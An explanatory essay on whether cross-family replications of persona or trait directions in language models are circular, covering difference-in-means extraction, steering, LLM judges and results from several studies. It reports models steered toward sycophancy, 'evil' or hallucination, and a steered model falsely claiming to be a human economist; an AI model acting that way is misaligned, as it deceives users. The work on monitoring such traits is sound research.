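# Whether a shared extraction pipeline makes cross-family replication of trait directions circular

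## What is a trait direction, and what counts as reproducing one in another model family?

A large language model computes long lists of numbers to choose each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Some of these numbers vary in an orderly way with properties of the text, such as its sentiment or truthfulness. A *trait direction* is a pattern in those numbers that researchers take to represent a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). Much of the literature calls it a "persona vector". Researchers can use a model's sycophancy direction to try to measure how sycophantic the model is being at a given moment, or to make it more or less sycophantic without retraining it.

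Researchers have reported such directions in Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and several others. A *model family* is a group of models that share a developer and a training lineage, and *cross-family replication* means obtaining the same finding in more than one family. A successful replication could mean that language models in general represent the trait in the same way, but it could also result from the procedure. Most of these studies use the same procedure on every model, with the same machine-written prompts and the same language model as judge. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the procedure does and what it could mean for two different models to have "the same" direction.

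### Activations, projection and steering

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads, uses to compute something, and adds the result to. A token's *activation* at a given layer is the value of this vector at that point in the stack. The number of entries in the vector is the same at every layer and is called the model's width. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) associate each persona with a direction in the space of activations, but note that nobody has yet defined "persona" precisely for language models. In practice, a written description and a scoring rubric define each persona.

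The usual way to find a trait direction is to collect text that shows the trait and text that shows its opposite, record the model's activations on both, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | opposite)

Here h is an activation at one chosen layer, and v is the trait direction at that layer. The method is called *difference in means*.

Suppose a model had activations with only two entries. Three responses that show the trait give (4, 5), (6, 5) and (5, 8), with a mean of (5, 6). Three responses that show the opposite give (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), with a mean of (2, 2). The trait direction is the difference between the two means, v = (3, 4), which has length 5.

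This vector has two uses. One is *projection*, which measures how far a new activation lies along the direction. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) computes it as s = a·v / ‖v‖, which means multiplying the activation a and the direction v entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the length of v. With v = (3, 4), the activation (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and the activation (5, 5) scores (15 + 20) / 5 = 7. The average trait-showing response scores 7.8 and the average opposite response 2.8, so the second activation looks much more like the trait than the first.

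*Steering* changes the activation while the model is generating text by adding a multiple of the direction, so h becomes h + αv. With α = 1, the activation (2, 1) becomes (5, 5), and its projection rises from 2 to 7. With α = −1, it becomes (−1, −3), and the projection falls to −3. Whether the model then writes more sycophantic text has to be checked in the text itself.

The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets of text, including differences unrelated to the trait. It also makes the choice of opposite part of the direction's definition. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) extracts directions for 1,036 concepts and treats each concept and its opposite as a unit, because the same concept can yield different directions when paired with different opposites. *BILLY* (2025) uses a neutral prompt of the "helpful assistant" kind instead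 of an opposite, and contrasts it with prompts for a professional role.

The resulting direction is an estimate that depends on how much text goes into it. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this using the *cosine*, a measure of agreement between two directions that runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposed). When they computed two directions for the same concept from separate batches of eight stories per side, the cosine between them was only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, it was 0.91 to 0.93.

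### The extraction pipeline, step by step

Most studies of trait directions now follow the procedure from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues. Later groups have reimplemented it many times and describe the same main steps.

The pipeline starts from a short written definition of the trait. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Big Five personality dimensions from psychology, defines "outgoing" in terms of social energy, talkativeness and assertiveness. A language model, in this case Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, acts as the *prompt writer*. It uses each definition to produce everything else the pipeline needs: five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message), forty questions and a rubric.

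Each pair of system prompts contains one instruction to show the trait and one to show its opposite. Karny and colleagues used Claude Haiku 3.5 to write the prompts. For empathy, it wrote one instruction to respond with deep understanding and compassion, and another to stick to facts and dismiss the person's emotional state. The questions describe situations where the trait could appear, such as how the model would support a close friend who has just lost a job. The pipeline uses half of the forty questions for extraction and keeps the other half for evaluation.

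The model under study then answers each extraction question under each system prompt. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original design uses ten responses per combination. With five prompts and twenty questions, that makes 1,000 responses on each side of the contrast. Many reimplementations collect fewer. Karny and colleagues collected 400 responses per trait. Kocielnik and colleagues used the same twelve questions for every trait and collected one response per combination, for a total of 120. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, so they replaced the system prompt with a third-person description of a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do.

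The next step filters the responses, because models do not always do what the system prompt asks. A second language model, the *LLM judge*, uses the rubric to score each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Karny and colleagues kept responses to a trait-seeking prompt if they scored above 50, and responses to an opposite prompt if they scored below 50. Several groups also ask the judge whether the response is coherent, and *Persona Matters* (2026) sets that threshold at 50 as well. Kocielnik and colleagues did not filter, so their averages include some replies in which the model only objected that an AI has no personal experiences.

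The researchers then record the activations at every layer for every token of each surviving response, average them over the tokens of the response and then over responses, and subtract one average from the other. The averages exclude the tokens of the system prompt and the question, but those tokens still influence the result because a transformer's activations at each token depend on the tokens before it.

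This gives one vector per layer, and researchers have to choose among them. According to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues tried every fourth layer and looked for those where steering worked best. Karny and colleagues instead had Claude Haiku write system prompts meant to express a trait at levels from 1 to 5, and picked the layer where projections tracked the intended level most closely.

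In the last step, researchers test the trait direction by adding it to the model's activations while the model answers the evaluation questions. The judge then scores the new answers with the same rubric. Feng and colleagues report a typical success for "outgoing", whose average score rose from 23.2 at α = −1 to 45.4 without steering, 85.0 at α = 1 and 97.7 at α = 2. The score for "self-interested" moved much less, starting at 7.7 and reaching only 20.8 at α = 2. A score that rises with α is the standard evidence that the pipeline has found a direction for the trait.

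### Why vectors from two families cannot be compared directly

For many pairs of models from different families, such as Qwen and Llama, we can't compute the cosine between the directions the pipeline extracts. A cosine requires two vectors with the same number of entries, and activations can differ in width from one model to another, as Scherbakov and colleagues note.

Equal widths would not help much, because the entries of an activation have no shared meaning across models. For example, a second model could be an exact copy of the two-entry model, except that it stores every activation rotated by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), with its weights adjusted to match. The copy would write the same text as the original in every situation, but its trait direction would be (−4, 3) instead of (3, 4). The cosine between these directions is 0, which means they are at right angles.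 In mathematical terms, the two models use different bases.

The scale of activations also differs between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared three models and found that the average variance of a single activation entry, among texts with the same label, was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. The same α can therefore have a large effect in one model and an imperceptible effect in another.

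These problems don't arise within a single lineage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took vectors from early training checkpoints of OLMo-3 and added them, unaltered, to the finished chat model. This works because the chat model was trained from those checkpoints and kept their coordinates.

Comparing directions between model families requires a map from one model's activation space to the other's. Sadeghi and Becker ran neutral sentences through both models and fitted a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's. To carry a steering direction from model A to model B, they apply the A-to-B map to it. A direction used for projection scores activations, so the natural procedure is to map B's activation into A's space and project it onto A's direction there. This is equivalent to multiplying A's direction by the transpose of the B-to-A map and projecting B's activation onto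 the result. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) restricts the map to a rotation and reports that differences between concepts, such as "dog" minus "cat", had a mean cosine of 0.91 across language models after rotation. Any such figure depends on the fitted map as well as the two models.

### Four claims that "it replicates" can make

Most replications of trait directions skip the translation and rerun the whole pipeline on the new model. "Replication" can then refer to any of four claims, which need separate names.

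The *extraction claim* is that the pipeline yields a direction in the new family. This claim is weak on its own, because subtracting two averages always gives some vector if there are responses on both sides. But it can still fail. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) got no direction for "evil" from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. A stronger version of the claim would add that two halves of the data give nearly the same vector, or that the vector separates texts that weren't used to compute it.

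The *steering claim* is that adding the new model's own direction to its activations brings out the trait in its answers. Testing this needs a baseline, because a large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes. Kocielnik and colleagues compare each effect with those of eight random directions added at the same layers and strengths. Comparing families also needs a common unit of strength. For this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues express the push as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at the layer where it is applied.

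The *relations claim* concerns how traits relate to one another. The cosines between every pair of trait directions in a model form a table called the *similarity matrix*, which does not depend on the model's coordinates. If the two-entry model has a second trait direction at (4, 3), its cosine with (3, 4) is 24/25, or 0.96. In the rotated copy the two directions are (−3, 4) and (−4, 3), and their cosine is still 0.96. The tables of two families can therefore be compared without a fitted map, to see whether traits that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Scherbakov and colleagues make this comparison over 536,130 pairs of concepts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) do something similar with character roles such as "consultant" or "ghost". They find the main axes along which the roles differ within each model, then check whether the roles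 fall in the same order along the corresponding axes of the other models.

Finally, the *prediction claim* is that projection onto the direction forecasts the same behavior in each family. Lu and colleagues track the projection from turn to turn in long conversations to see whether it signals that a model is drifting out of its usual assistant character. Karny and colleagues project the last token of a user's system prompt, before the conversation begins, to estimate what kind of chatbot the prompt will create. A successful prediction adds little to the steering claim if the pipeline's own judge scores the behavior with the pipeline's own rubric. It adds more if the behavior is *held out*, meaning that it played no part in extraction and researchers can score it without the pipeline's definition or judge.

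Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the others. Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three model families, testing whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that best steers toward it. The two directions differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept they tried. Similarity matrices could also match perfectly between two models even if steering worked in neither.

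### What stays fixed and what the new model supplies

Researchers who apply the pipeline to a new model family usually reuse its materials. Izawa and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used system prompts published by Chen and colleagues for four of their six traits, and GPT-4.1-mini judged both models. Zeng and colleagues store each trait's questions, instructions and judge prompt in one file, which they load for both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Lu and colleagues ran a larger study on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. All three models were given the same 275 roles, with system prompts written by Claude Sonnet 4, and the same 240 questions for every role, and were scored by the same judge.

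| Part of the pipeline | Where it comes from in a rerun on a new family |
|---|---|
| Trait definition | Fixed |
| Contrastive system prompts | Fixed |
| Extraction and evaluation questions | Fixed |
| Rubric and LLM judge | Fixed |
| Rules for filtering, averaging and subtracting | Fixed |
| Responses to the questions | New model |
| Activations on those responses | New model |
| Selection of responses that enter the average | New model's responses, fixed judge |
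| Layer and steering strength | Researchers' choice, usually from the new model's scores under the fixed judge |

The new model has some latitude in its responses. Kocielnik and colleagues told four models, in identical words, to be risk-seeking and bold, and asked how they liked to spend a free afternoon. Qwen2.5-7B wrote about skateboard tricks and Ministral-3-8B about betting at a casino, while OLMo-3-7B began by saying that it has no free time. But the shared instruction and question could by themselves make the four models' trait directions look alike.

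The last two rows of the table depend partly on the model and partly on the shared judge. Each model produces its own refusals and halfhearted answers, but the judge uses the same standard in every family to decide which to exclude. Zeng and colleagues most often found the best layer to be layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, but in both models "best" meant the layer where steering raised the judge's score the most.

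In some designs, the new model contributes less. Scherbakov and colleagues generated about two million stories with two other language models and gave the same stories to every model they studied, so each studied model contributes only its activations.

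## Which parts of a successful replication could the pipeline produce by itself?

Suppose the pipeline finds a sycophancy direction in each of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and steering with it raises the judge's sycophancy score in all three. The models may share some internal structure, such as a variable that controls how much each one defers to the user across many situations. Or the directions may be artifacts of the pipeline that capture only what the shared prompts instructed the models to write.

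The pipeline could produce such an artifact if the prompt writer treated sycophancy mainly as gushing praise. The prompts would ask for it, the three models would supply it, and the difference in means would point toward a gushing tone. Steering would make each model gush, and the judge would give high scores because the same person wrote the rubric. Nobody would have checked whether the models abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it, which is closer to what sycophancy means.

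### The argument, premise by premise

The charge of circularity rests on five premises:

1. One written definition shapes the whole test, because the prompts, questions and rubric all derive from it.
2. Any model that follows instructions writes different text when told to show a trait than when told to show its opposite. Its activations then differ too, so the subtraction gives a direction however the model organizes traits internally.
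3. The same judge selects the evidence and grades the result, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge of their own study. The direction therefore comes from text that the judge already counts as showing the trait.
4. A direction that captured only the instructed way of writing would therefore usually pass the pipeline's tests.
5. Researchers carry these materials and the judge unchanged to the next model family, where an artifact would pass for the same reasons.

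If all five premises hold, we should roughly expect replication to succeed in a second family, or a fifth, even if the models share no trait structure. Published methods confirm most of the premises for most studies, but the premise that an artifact would usually pass the replication test still needs evidence.

Calling the replication "circular" could mean that the test cannot fail, so passing it is no evidence (*strict circularity*), or that the test would rarely fail even if the claim were false, so passing it is only *weak evidence*. The pipeline as a whole is not strictly circular, because it has failed for some traits in some models. The weaker objection is more serious, and its strength depends on how often an artifact would pass the test.

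### What five successes are worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a passed test. Each pass multiplies the odds in favor of real structure by this ratio:

P(pass | real structure) / P(pass | artifact)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that real structure passes the pipeline's test 95% of the time and an artifact passes 90% of the time. One pass multiplies the odds that the structure is real by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Five passes, one from each of five model families, multiply the odds by (0.95/0.90)⁵, or about 1.31. This raises a starting probability of 50% to about 57%.

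Suppose researchers use a different test, which real structure also passes 95% of the time but an artifact passes only 20% of the time. A single pass multiplies the odds by 4.75 and raises the same person's confidence that the structure is real from 50% to 83%. With the pipeline's own test, the same increase would take passes in 29 model families.

Even the factor of 1.31 is too high, because it depends on the five results being independent. Prompts that produce a passing artifact in Qwen will probably produce one in Llama too. In the extreme case, where all five families pass or fail together under either explanation, five passes count as one and a probability of 50% rises only to 51%. Under strict circularity, both pass rates are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays the same however many families pass.

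A failed replication is more informative here than a successful one. With the first set of numbers, replication fails 5% of the time if the structure is real and 10% of the time if it is an artifact, so a single failure halves the odds that the structure is real. It would take 13 successes to restore those odds.

### How far the pipeline guarantees each claim

The pipeline could most easily produce the extraction claim by itself, since that claim requires only a model that writes different text under opposite instructions. The stronger versions of the claim add less than they seem to. Directions extracted from two halves of the data will match as readily for an artifact as for a trait, because both halves contain the same gushing language.

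Separating the two sets of text is also easy when activations have thousands of entries. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) points out that a flat boundary in a 100-dimensional space can always separate 100 data points perfectly, even if both groups come from the same distribution. Testing on new texts removes that problem, but if the same contrastive prompts produced the new texts, the two sets still differ in the ways the prompts instructed.

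The steering claim depends more on the model, because its later layers have to turn the added vector into the intended kind of writing, and the prompts cannot ensure that. Passing the steering test therefore shows that the direction has a causal effect on what the model writes, but not which property of the text it controls. For example, a direction that makes the text gushing would easily beat the random baseline directions.

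Kocielnik and colleagues found a case of this. They extracted directions from instructions such as to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible, then used them to steer models playing games of chance, which made the models play more riskily. When they removed twelve components representing surface features, such as task wording, response format and large quantities, from the directions, only 32% of the effect on play remained. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues, so much of the apparent appetite for risk was a tendency to choose bigger numbers.

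For the relations claim, the risk comes from the texts. If the prompts for "evil" and "toxic" use similar words, their directions may be close together in any model that has learned English. Kocielnik and colleagues also compared nine ways of building a risk-taking direction in four models, using four kinds of source material: task instructions, the model's own choices, descriptions of risk-takers and broad personality profiles. The combination of source materials behind each pair of directions explained 60% of the variation in how closely the pair aligned, while the model explained 0.6%. All nine methods targeted the same trait, so the method clearly had a large influence on the direction. The model's tiny share is harder to interpret, because the four models could really be alike or the shared materials could have made them look alike.

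An artifact of the pipeline is least likely to produce a successful prediction, provided that the behavior is held out. The gushing direction would have to predict which conversations end with the model abandoning a correct answer. It might do so if gushing and giving in are correlated in that model, but that would be a real connection that nobody wrote into the prompts.

### A validation that stayed inside the pipeline

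Karny and colleagues used Claude Haiku to write both the materials from which they extracted eight trait directions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the system prompts on which they validated those directions. The validation therefore shared its main input, text written by Haiku, with the extraction. The prompts were graded from level 1 to level 5, with five per level, or 25 per trait. The researchers measured how closely the relationship between requested level and projection followed a straight line.

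The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the projections for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It explained 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

These results are still some evidence. The directions came from activations on Llama's answers, but the check used system prompts that Llama had not yet answered. The extraction contrasted only two poles, yet the projections rose through the levels between them. The check was not strictly circular, since it gave a poor result for hallucination.

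Haiku's output determined what both empathetic instructions and level 4 empathy looked like. If Haiku tends to express empathy with certain stock phrases, they could appear in both sets of prompts and produce a good fit. Karny and colleagues recognized part of this problem and used GPT-4.1-mini, a model from another company, to filter Llama's responses. But the graded prompts still came from Haiku, and the analysis did not measure how the resulting chatbots behaved.

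Their user study relies less on Haiku. Eighty people wrote their own system prompts for an emotional-support chatbot and guessed how strongly it would show each trait. The guesses correlated with the projections for every trait label the researchers could analyze (0.68 for empathy), so the directions probably don't respond only to Haiku's style. However, people guessed before talking to the chatbot, so the guesses and the projections are both based on the same prompt.

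Karny and colleagues then treated the projections as the truth and concluded that people had misjudged eleven of the fifteen trait labels. That conclusion also depends on Haiku, because the researchers set the ends of the scale using the most extreme prompts Haiku could write. A person who "overestimated" honesty may only have written a less extreme prompt than Haiku's. Whether the person or the projection was right depends on how the chatbot behaved, and the paper has one anecdote about that. A participant who had asked for truth and honesty complained that the display gave them little weight, and said the chatbot then presented false information. In that case, the projection may have been more accurate than the participant's expectation.

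### The same problem in psychology

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) call every psychological test a "trait-method unit" because a score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it, including the response format or the habits of the rater. Their examples include data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, in which two traits measured the same way correlated far more strongly than two measures of one trait. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty.

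Campbell and Fiske distinguish *reliability*, which is agreement between very similar methods, from *validity*, which requires agreement between very different ones. They argue that researchers who use a single method cannot tell the trait's contribution from the method's, and they recommend measuring several traits by several methods.

*Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) defines *common-method variance* as variance that comes from the measurement method rather than the thing measured. It cites an estimate by Cote and Buckley, based on 70 studies, that method effects and similar systematic errors make up about 26% of the variance in a typical measure. In studies that compared shared and separate methods, one variable explained about 35% of the variance in another when the method was shared and 11% when it was not.

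Podsakoff and colleagues also give a formula for the correlation that researchers will observe between two measures:

r(observed) = r(traits) × √(t₁t₂) + r(methods) × √(m₁m₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the shares of each measure's variance due to the trait, and m₁ and m₂ are the shares due to the method. For typical attitude questionnaires, they take t as 0.298, m as 0.407 and the correlation between methods as 0.556. Two unrelated attitudes then show a correlation of 0.556 × 0.407, or 0.23. Two perfectly correlated attitudes show only 0.298 + 0.23, or about 0.52. Method effects can therefore hide a real relationship as well as create a false one.

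These effects arise partly because human raters have beliefs about which traits go together, and their ratings partly reproduce those beliefs. The pipeline's prompt writer could have a similar effect. If it associates sycophancy with cheerfulness, it could put cheerfulness into every sycophancy prompt, and the link would then appear in each new family. Kocielnik and colleagues warn of a related problem, a "representational analogue of common-method variance", in which the texts used to build a direction and the questionnaire used to test it may share features inside the model even if they share no wording.

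The percentages from psychology do not carry over, since they describe people filling in questionnaires. A deeper difference is that in psychology a shared method raises all the correlations together, so researchers can still check whether measures of the same trait agree more than measures of different traits do. Campbell and Fiske accept that independence is a matter of degree, and allow for "relative validity" when two methods overlap.

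That works if the shared part of the method is the same for every trait, as with the pipeline's averaging rule. But some of the shared material, such as the prompts, is specific to each trait. The sycophancy prompts could make Qwen's sycophancy direction resemble Llama's without making either resemble the humor direction, and a real trait would produce the same pattern.

### Double dipping in neuroscience

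In brain imaging, "circular" usually refers to the reuse of data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues studied experiments in which researchers first pick out brain regions that respond to some condition, then use the same recordings to measure how strongly those regions respond. The first step favors regions where random noise happened to increase the measured response, so the second step overestimates the effect.

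They demonstrated this with recordings from people who viewed pictures of objects and judged them in one of two ways. After choosing brain locations with the full dataset, they could apparently decode both the kind of object and the type of judgment with over 90% accuracy. The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they chose the locations with separate data, accuracy fell to chance (50%) on the random numbers and for the type of judgment in the real recordings. For the kind of object, it fell to about 75%, so that effect was real but smaller than it had looked. Of the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis with this flaw.

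Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish *completely* circular analyses, in which the assumptions determine the result regardless of the data, from the more common kind, in which the assumptions distort a result that still reflects the data. This distinction closely matches the one between strict circularity and weak evidence.

Trait-direction studies sometimes double dip in the original sense, using the same data for selection and evaluation. Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best average fit on the same graded prompts they used for their reported results. This probably inflated the results only modestly, because they chose a single layer for all eight traits.

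*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis as using the same data first to define the variables and then to test them. Cross-family replication does not reuse data in this way, because a new model family supplies new responses and new activations, so the standard remedy of splitting the data does not help. The pipeline already keeps half of its questions for evaluation, but both halves come from the same prompt writer and the same definition.

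A broader meaning of "circular" fits better. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) applies the word to studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in the field over a decade. Rubinov recommends building a benchmark from existing knowledge and checking whether the proposed discovery goes beyond it. For trait directions, we already know that chat models follow instructions and that their activations reflect what they write. A replication is informative to the extent that it finds something these two facts don't predict.

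### Robustness and independence in the philosophy of science

Philosophers call a result *robust* if several independent methods lead to it. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) explains the appeal of such results with probability. If each of m independent methods fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ. If three independent methods each misclassify an artifact as a trait 20% of the time, all three will do so in 0.8% of cases. If their errors have the same cause, the figure stays at 20%.

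Wimsatt's example of false robustness comes from evolutionary biology. Twelve mathematical models all predicted that natural selection between groups of organisms should rarely matter, even though some of the biologists who built them were sympathetic to the idea. Michael Wade then found strong group selection in experiments with flour beetles and went back to the models. Each model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five of the models made all five. Each assumption made group selection look weaker than it was.

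The pipeline resembles this case, with shared prompts in place of shared assumptions. But the twelve models were methods for studying nature, while Qwen and Llama are themselves being studied, so adding a model family only applies the same method to another object.

Stegenga and Menon discuss the philosopher Ian Hacking's point that we trust an image more if different kinds of microscope show it. They explain that requiring independence is meant to ensure that agreement comes from the object and not from an error-prone feature the methods share. Rerunning the pipeline on five families is more like viewing five specimens through one microscope. Any scratch on the lens will appear in all five images, but so will anything the specimens have in common.

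Philosophers still disagree about what independence requires. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, rejects the usual probabilistic definitions and proposes one based on explanation, while Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of his account. The practical issue is simpler for trait directions, because we already know the rival explanation, which is that the shared prompts, definition or judge produced the result. A new test helps if these could not easily account for a pass.

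### Why researchers keep the procedure fixed

A good reply to the charge of circularity is that models are comparable only if researchers treat them in the same way. If Claude wrote the prompts for Qwen and GPT wrote those for Llama, any difference between the results could come from the prompts. When Kocielnik and colleagues compare sources of steering directions, they likewise keep the extraction method the same wherever they can, so that differences in the results reflect the source material.

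Another part of the reply is that each model produces its own activations. A prompt can specify what a model should write, but it cannot determine how the model represents that text or whether its later layers will respond when researchers add the direction back in. Experimenters routinely give different subjects the same stimulus, as when patients in a drug trial receive the same pill, and this does not make their experiments circular.

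This is enough to refute the strict charge of circularity, and it shows that a fixed procedure helps explain differences between models. If steering works in Qwen and fails in Llama under identical conditions, the cause must lie in the models, even if the prompts merely suit one better than the other. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the shared procedure could have produced it. In the drug trial, a placebo group addresses this problem by showing what happens without the drug. Random steering directions are only a partial equivalent, because they show what happens without any prompts but not what happens with prompts that produce the right style of writing without the trait.

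Researchers can also keep the models comparable without relying on a single procedure. They can run every family with one prompt writer and judge, then run every family again with different ones. If the results agree across rounds as well as across families, anyone who still suspects an artifact has to explain why different prompt writers and judges produced the same one.

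## Does the same pipeline ever fail or give different answers in different models?

If the pipeline were strictly circular, it would find every trait in every model, with the same relations among the traits. Three groups have run the same or nearly the same materials on models from different developers. All three found considerable agreement, but also failures and differences.

### A map of 53 traits in two models

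Zeng and colleagues ran the pipeline on 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen traits describe how a clinician might talk to a patient, eight describe how a teacher treats young children, and nine describe how an AI agent carries out tasks. The other nineteen are generic traits such as sarcasm, sycophancy and the Big Five.

They label each trait based on two numbers. The *baseline* is the judge's average score, from 0 to 100, for the model's unsteered answers. The *gain* is the rise in that score when they steer at α = 2.5, averaged over all the layers they tried.

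- A trait is *natural* if the baseline is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10. The model already shows the trait, and steering adds little.
- It is *steerable* if the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at least 10.
- It is *intractable* if the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at most 10, or if the pipeline yields no usable direction at all.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B (steerable / natural / intractable) | gpt-oss-20b (steerable / natural / intractable) |
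|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 (without "evil") |
| Elementary education | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The clinician maps are nearly identical in the two models, with 15 of the 17 labels matching. Both models have the same six natural traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, and differ only in which trait is intractable. The labels for the generic traits agree less. Steering toward sycophancy, hallucination, hyperbole, sarcasm and impoliteness worked in both models, but given the counts, at least 8 of the 18 traits labeled in both models must have different labels. Qwen3-8B showed few of these traits by default and moved toward nearly all of them under steering, while gpt-oss-20b already showed seven and resisted steering toward four.

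The pipeline failed on gpt-oss-20b for the nineteenth generic trait, "evil", because the model refused to write the examples. Zeng and colleagues later recovered a working "evil" direction for gpt-oss-20b from a related model, so the failure did not mean the model lacked one.

The agreements are weaker evidence than they look in the table, because the labels depend mostly on how the models behave without steering. Zeng and colleagues predicted each label from the baseline alone, except that they marked a trait intractable if the model refused to write examples. They got 49 of 53 labels right for Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 for gpt-oss-20b. All nine agentic traits are natural in both models, meaning the judge found both models resourceful, collaborative and so on by default. That agreement tells us little about the directions, since a score that starts near the top has little room to rise.

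Steering succeeded for 28 of 29 traits in Qwen3-8B and 18 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b, excluding the natural traits and counting "evil" as a failure. Some natural traits also gave surprising results. For example, steering gpt-oss-20b toward humor lowered its humor score by an average of 27 points.

The exact counts depend on the gain cutoff. Moving it to 5 or 15 changed up to 10 labels per model, while moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed none. Average gains were smaller in gpt-oss-20b in all four domains (11.3 points against 21.4 for the generic traits), so its traits are less likely to reach a fixed cutoff. The gap in generic traits remained under all these cutoffs, but gpt-oss-20b also judged the answers, including its own. Zeng and colleagues call the contrasts between the models exploratory because the two differ in family, size and post-training (the later training that turns a text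 predictor into an assistant).

### One shared axis and others that differ

In the study of character roles by Lu and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each gave 1,200 answers for each of the 275 roles. The judge sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the study averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, and each average counted as a *role vector* if it came from at least ten answers. This left 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

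The main axes of variation come from principal component analysis, in which each successive component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. To compare components across models, Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role aligned with a component in each model, then correlated the results.

The first component matched closely across models, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair. Roles such as bard and ghost are at one end, and evaluators, reviewers, consultants and the model's default assistant character are at the other.

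In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as a swarm or hive to individuals such as a teenager, and it correlated at 0.89 between the two models. Gemma's second component runs from informal roles to systematic ones and correlated below 0.61 with the other two. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to either.

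Accounting for 70% of the variance among role vectors also took different numbers of components, with 4 for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama, so the shared list of roles did not fix this number. The number rises with model size, but with only one model from each family, the effects of size and family can't be separated.

The models also differed when steered. Lu and colleagues gave them professional roles, such as economist or debugger, and pushed their activations away from the assistant end of the axis. Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human, in one case an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman characters equally often. All three models received the same roles and questions, so the materials alone did not determine the outcome.

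Lu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of roles, using the standard contrastive prompts. This time the models looked more alike. Gemma and Qwen needed 4 components to reach 70% of the variance and Llama needed 7, and all correlations on the first three components were at least 0.70. One possible reason is that the trait prompts specify both sides of the contrast, whereas the role prompts specify only the role. If so, the models agreed more when the shared prompts determined more of the text, as we would expect if the agreement were an artifact of the prompts. But the models may also represent traits more similarly than they represent roles.

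### Two models followed through training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked when trait directions first appear during pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3-7B, then repeated the work on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different training recipe. The developers of both models have published intermediate versions, or checkpoints.

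In OLMo-3, the pipeline produced no working directions until about 0.22% of pretraining, because the model's earlier text was incoherent or did not show the trait. In Apertus, directions already existed at the first available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining. This supports early emergence in general, but without earlier checkpoints it can't show whether Apertus has directions as early as OLMo-3 does.

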